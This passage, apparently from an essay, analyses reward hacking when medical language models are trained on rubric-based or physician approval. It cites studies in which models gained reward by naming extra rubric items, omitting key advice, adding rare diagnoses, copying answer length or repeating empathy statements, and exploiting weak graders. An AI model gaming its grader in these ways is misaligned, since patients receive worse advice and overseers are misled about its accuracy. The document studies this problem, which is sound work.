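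The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item from the rubric, without explaining it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. This result is close to the trade that premise 4 describes, although software assigned the reward.

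Giving credit for a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them recovered part of the loss. Training the model to imitate example answers avoided the loss altogether. The problem therefore came from how the researchers turned the rubric into a reward, and other ways of training on medical feedback do not necessarily share it.

The trained model's score on the physicians' criteria fell by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, but by only 8.2 when the judge came from the same model family as the training grader.

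Before training, the related judge passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria. After training, that share rose to between 44% and 46%. Training had produced answers that a judge resembling the original grader was especially likely to pass, much as premise 4 predicts for human raters. But both judges were language models, and the trained model was far smaller than the models companies offer to patients.

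*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal with a different small model. Three leading language models compared its medical answers before and after training. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but the judges scored them lower for factual correctness, relevance and conciseness.

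About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether it was correct or avoided a fault. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should include, but they can't anticipate every false statement it might make. Judging answers by overall impression caught faults here that the rubric missed, while the reverse happened in the car accident example, so developers probably need both rubrics and overall judgments.

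The quality of the grader also mattered. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria that the grader newly marked as met. The share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a better one. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer contained only one of two required elements. If human raters work the same way, more careful physicians would reduce the problem without eliminating it.

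Other medical projects have had cruder versions of this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models added rare diseases to every case or gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes models for medical images that copied the length of the preferred answers without becoming more accurate. Early in the training of *Doctor-R1* (2025), the model repeated empathetic statements, which raised its empathy score, but gave little information. People noticed because they reviewed about 50 high-scoring conversations a day. Such reviews work well for finding obvious faults, but they can't measure how many subtle ones remain.

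### Inbox clinicians and paid raters

A developer could fairly object that clinicians clearing an inbox differ from the people who rate answers for training. Biro's physicians were trying to finish a series of messages, while a paid reviewer is hired to judge the answer. Reviewers can have more time, instructions about what to look for and permission to consult references. In the radiology experiment that asked readers to find errors, they caught 80% or more. A developer can also have several physicians check the same answer.

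This objection is a good reason not to apply Biro's miss rates to training, but a weaker reason to reject premise 2. Clinicians who spent about 11 minutes searching each AI-written summary for omissions still missed half of the listed omissions. Reviewers also tend to miss the same things, so adding more reviewers has limited benefit. Paid raters can be hurried too. In the comparison of OpenEvidence with other models, physicians completed half of their ratings in about two minutes or less.

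### Planted errors and errors that survive training

Another objection is that researchers wrote or chose the planted errors, so training did not produce them. A generic reply to a child with ketoacidosis may be harder to catch than the mistakes a current model typically makes. If so, tests with planted errors overstate how often raters miss errors.

They could equally understate it. If training removes the errors that raters notice, the remaining errors will be harder to notice than a random sample of errors. More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM, the medical safety test, were omissions, which fits this account. But most would probably be omissions anyway, because a treatment plan has many items to leave out, and people leave out a great deal without any such training.

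Researchers could settle this by having physicians review answers from one model before and after it was trained on other physicians' approval. A separate group with the charts and plenty of time would identify the errors. If the reviewers missed a larger share of the errors after training, premise 4 would have direct medical support. The number of missed errors would also matter, because missing a larger share of a much smaller total could still leave patients safer.

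### Rising medical accuracy

Medical accuracy has improved greatly while developers have been using human feedback. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year. OpenAI's monitoring of real conversations has since shown a steep fall in flagged factual problems, and current models do well on cases with known diagnoses. If a strong version of the argument were right, and training on approval mainly taught models to hide mistakes, these results should have been much worse.

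The objection refutes the claim that such training makes medical models worse overall. It doesn't show that training on approval caused the improvement, because developers also use larger models, better data and rewards for answers that software can check. It also doesn't rule out that the remaining errors are unusually hard to see. Suppose training cuts obvious errors from 20 to 2 per 100 answers and hidden errors from 5 to 4. Total errors fall from 25 to 6, which is good for patients, but hidden errors grow from a fifth of the total to two thirds, so physicians who review the new model's answers will catch a smaller share of its errors.

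Averages can also hide unreliable answers. The same survey reports that performance on HealthBench dropped by a third in the worst case, and that models still did not reliably recognize emergencies or ask for missing context. Those were 2025 models, and OpenAI reports fewer such failures in its newer ones.

### Exams, patient outcomes and outside tests

In addition to human approval, developers can use exam answer keys and patient outcomes, which don't depend on how well the advice reads. These checks can reveal errors that raters miss, so the argument is weaker for a model that has passed several of them.

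Each check covers only part of the problem, though. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, training on rubric totals halved the score on the main decision but lowered the exam score by only 2.6 points. Training it to imitate example answers improved the main decision but lowered the exam score by 5.7 points, so the exam would have been a poor guide to which model gave patients better advice. Patient outcomes are more relevant but harder to measure, as the inconclusive trial in Nairobi showed.

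A benchmark is also a weaker check if the same people shape the product and the test. Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* reports that many of the physicians who helped develop ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, also took part in HealthBench. Their experience is valuable in both roles, but they might overlook the same things in both.

Outside tests reduce this risk. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February, ChatGPT Health did not send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians considered emergencies (Healthcare Brew, 2026). OpenAI has changed its models since then, so the figure may no longer apply. The study also relied on clinicians' judgment, but they judged how urgent each case was, which they could do without being swayed by a well-written answer.
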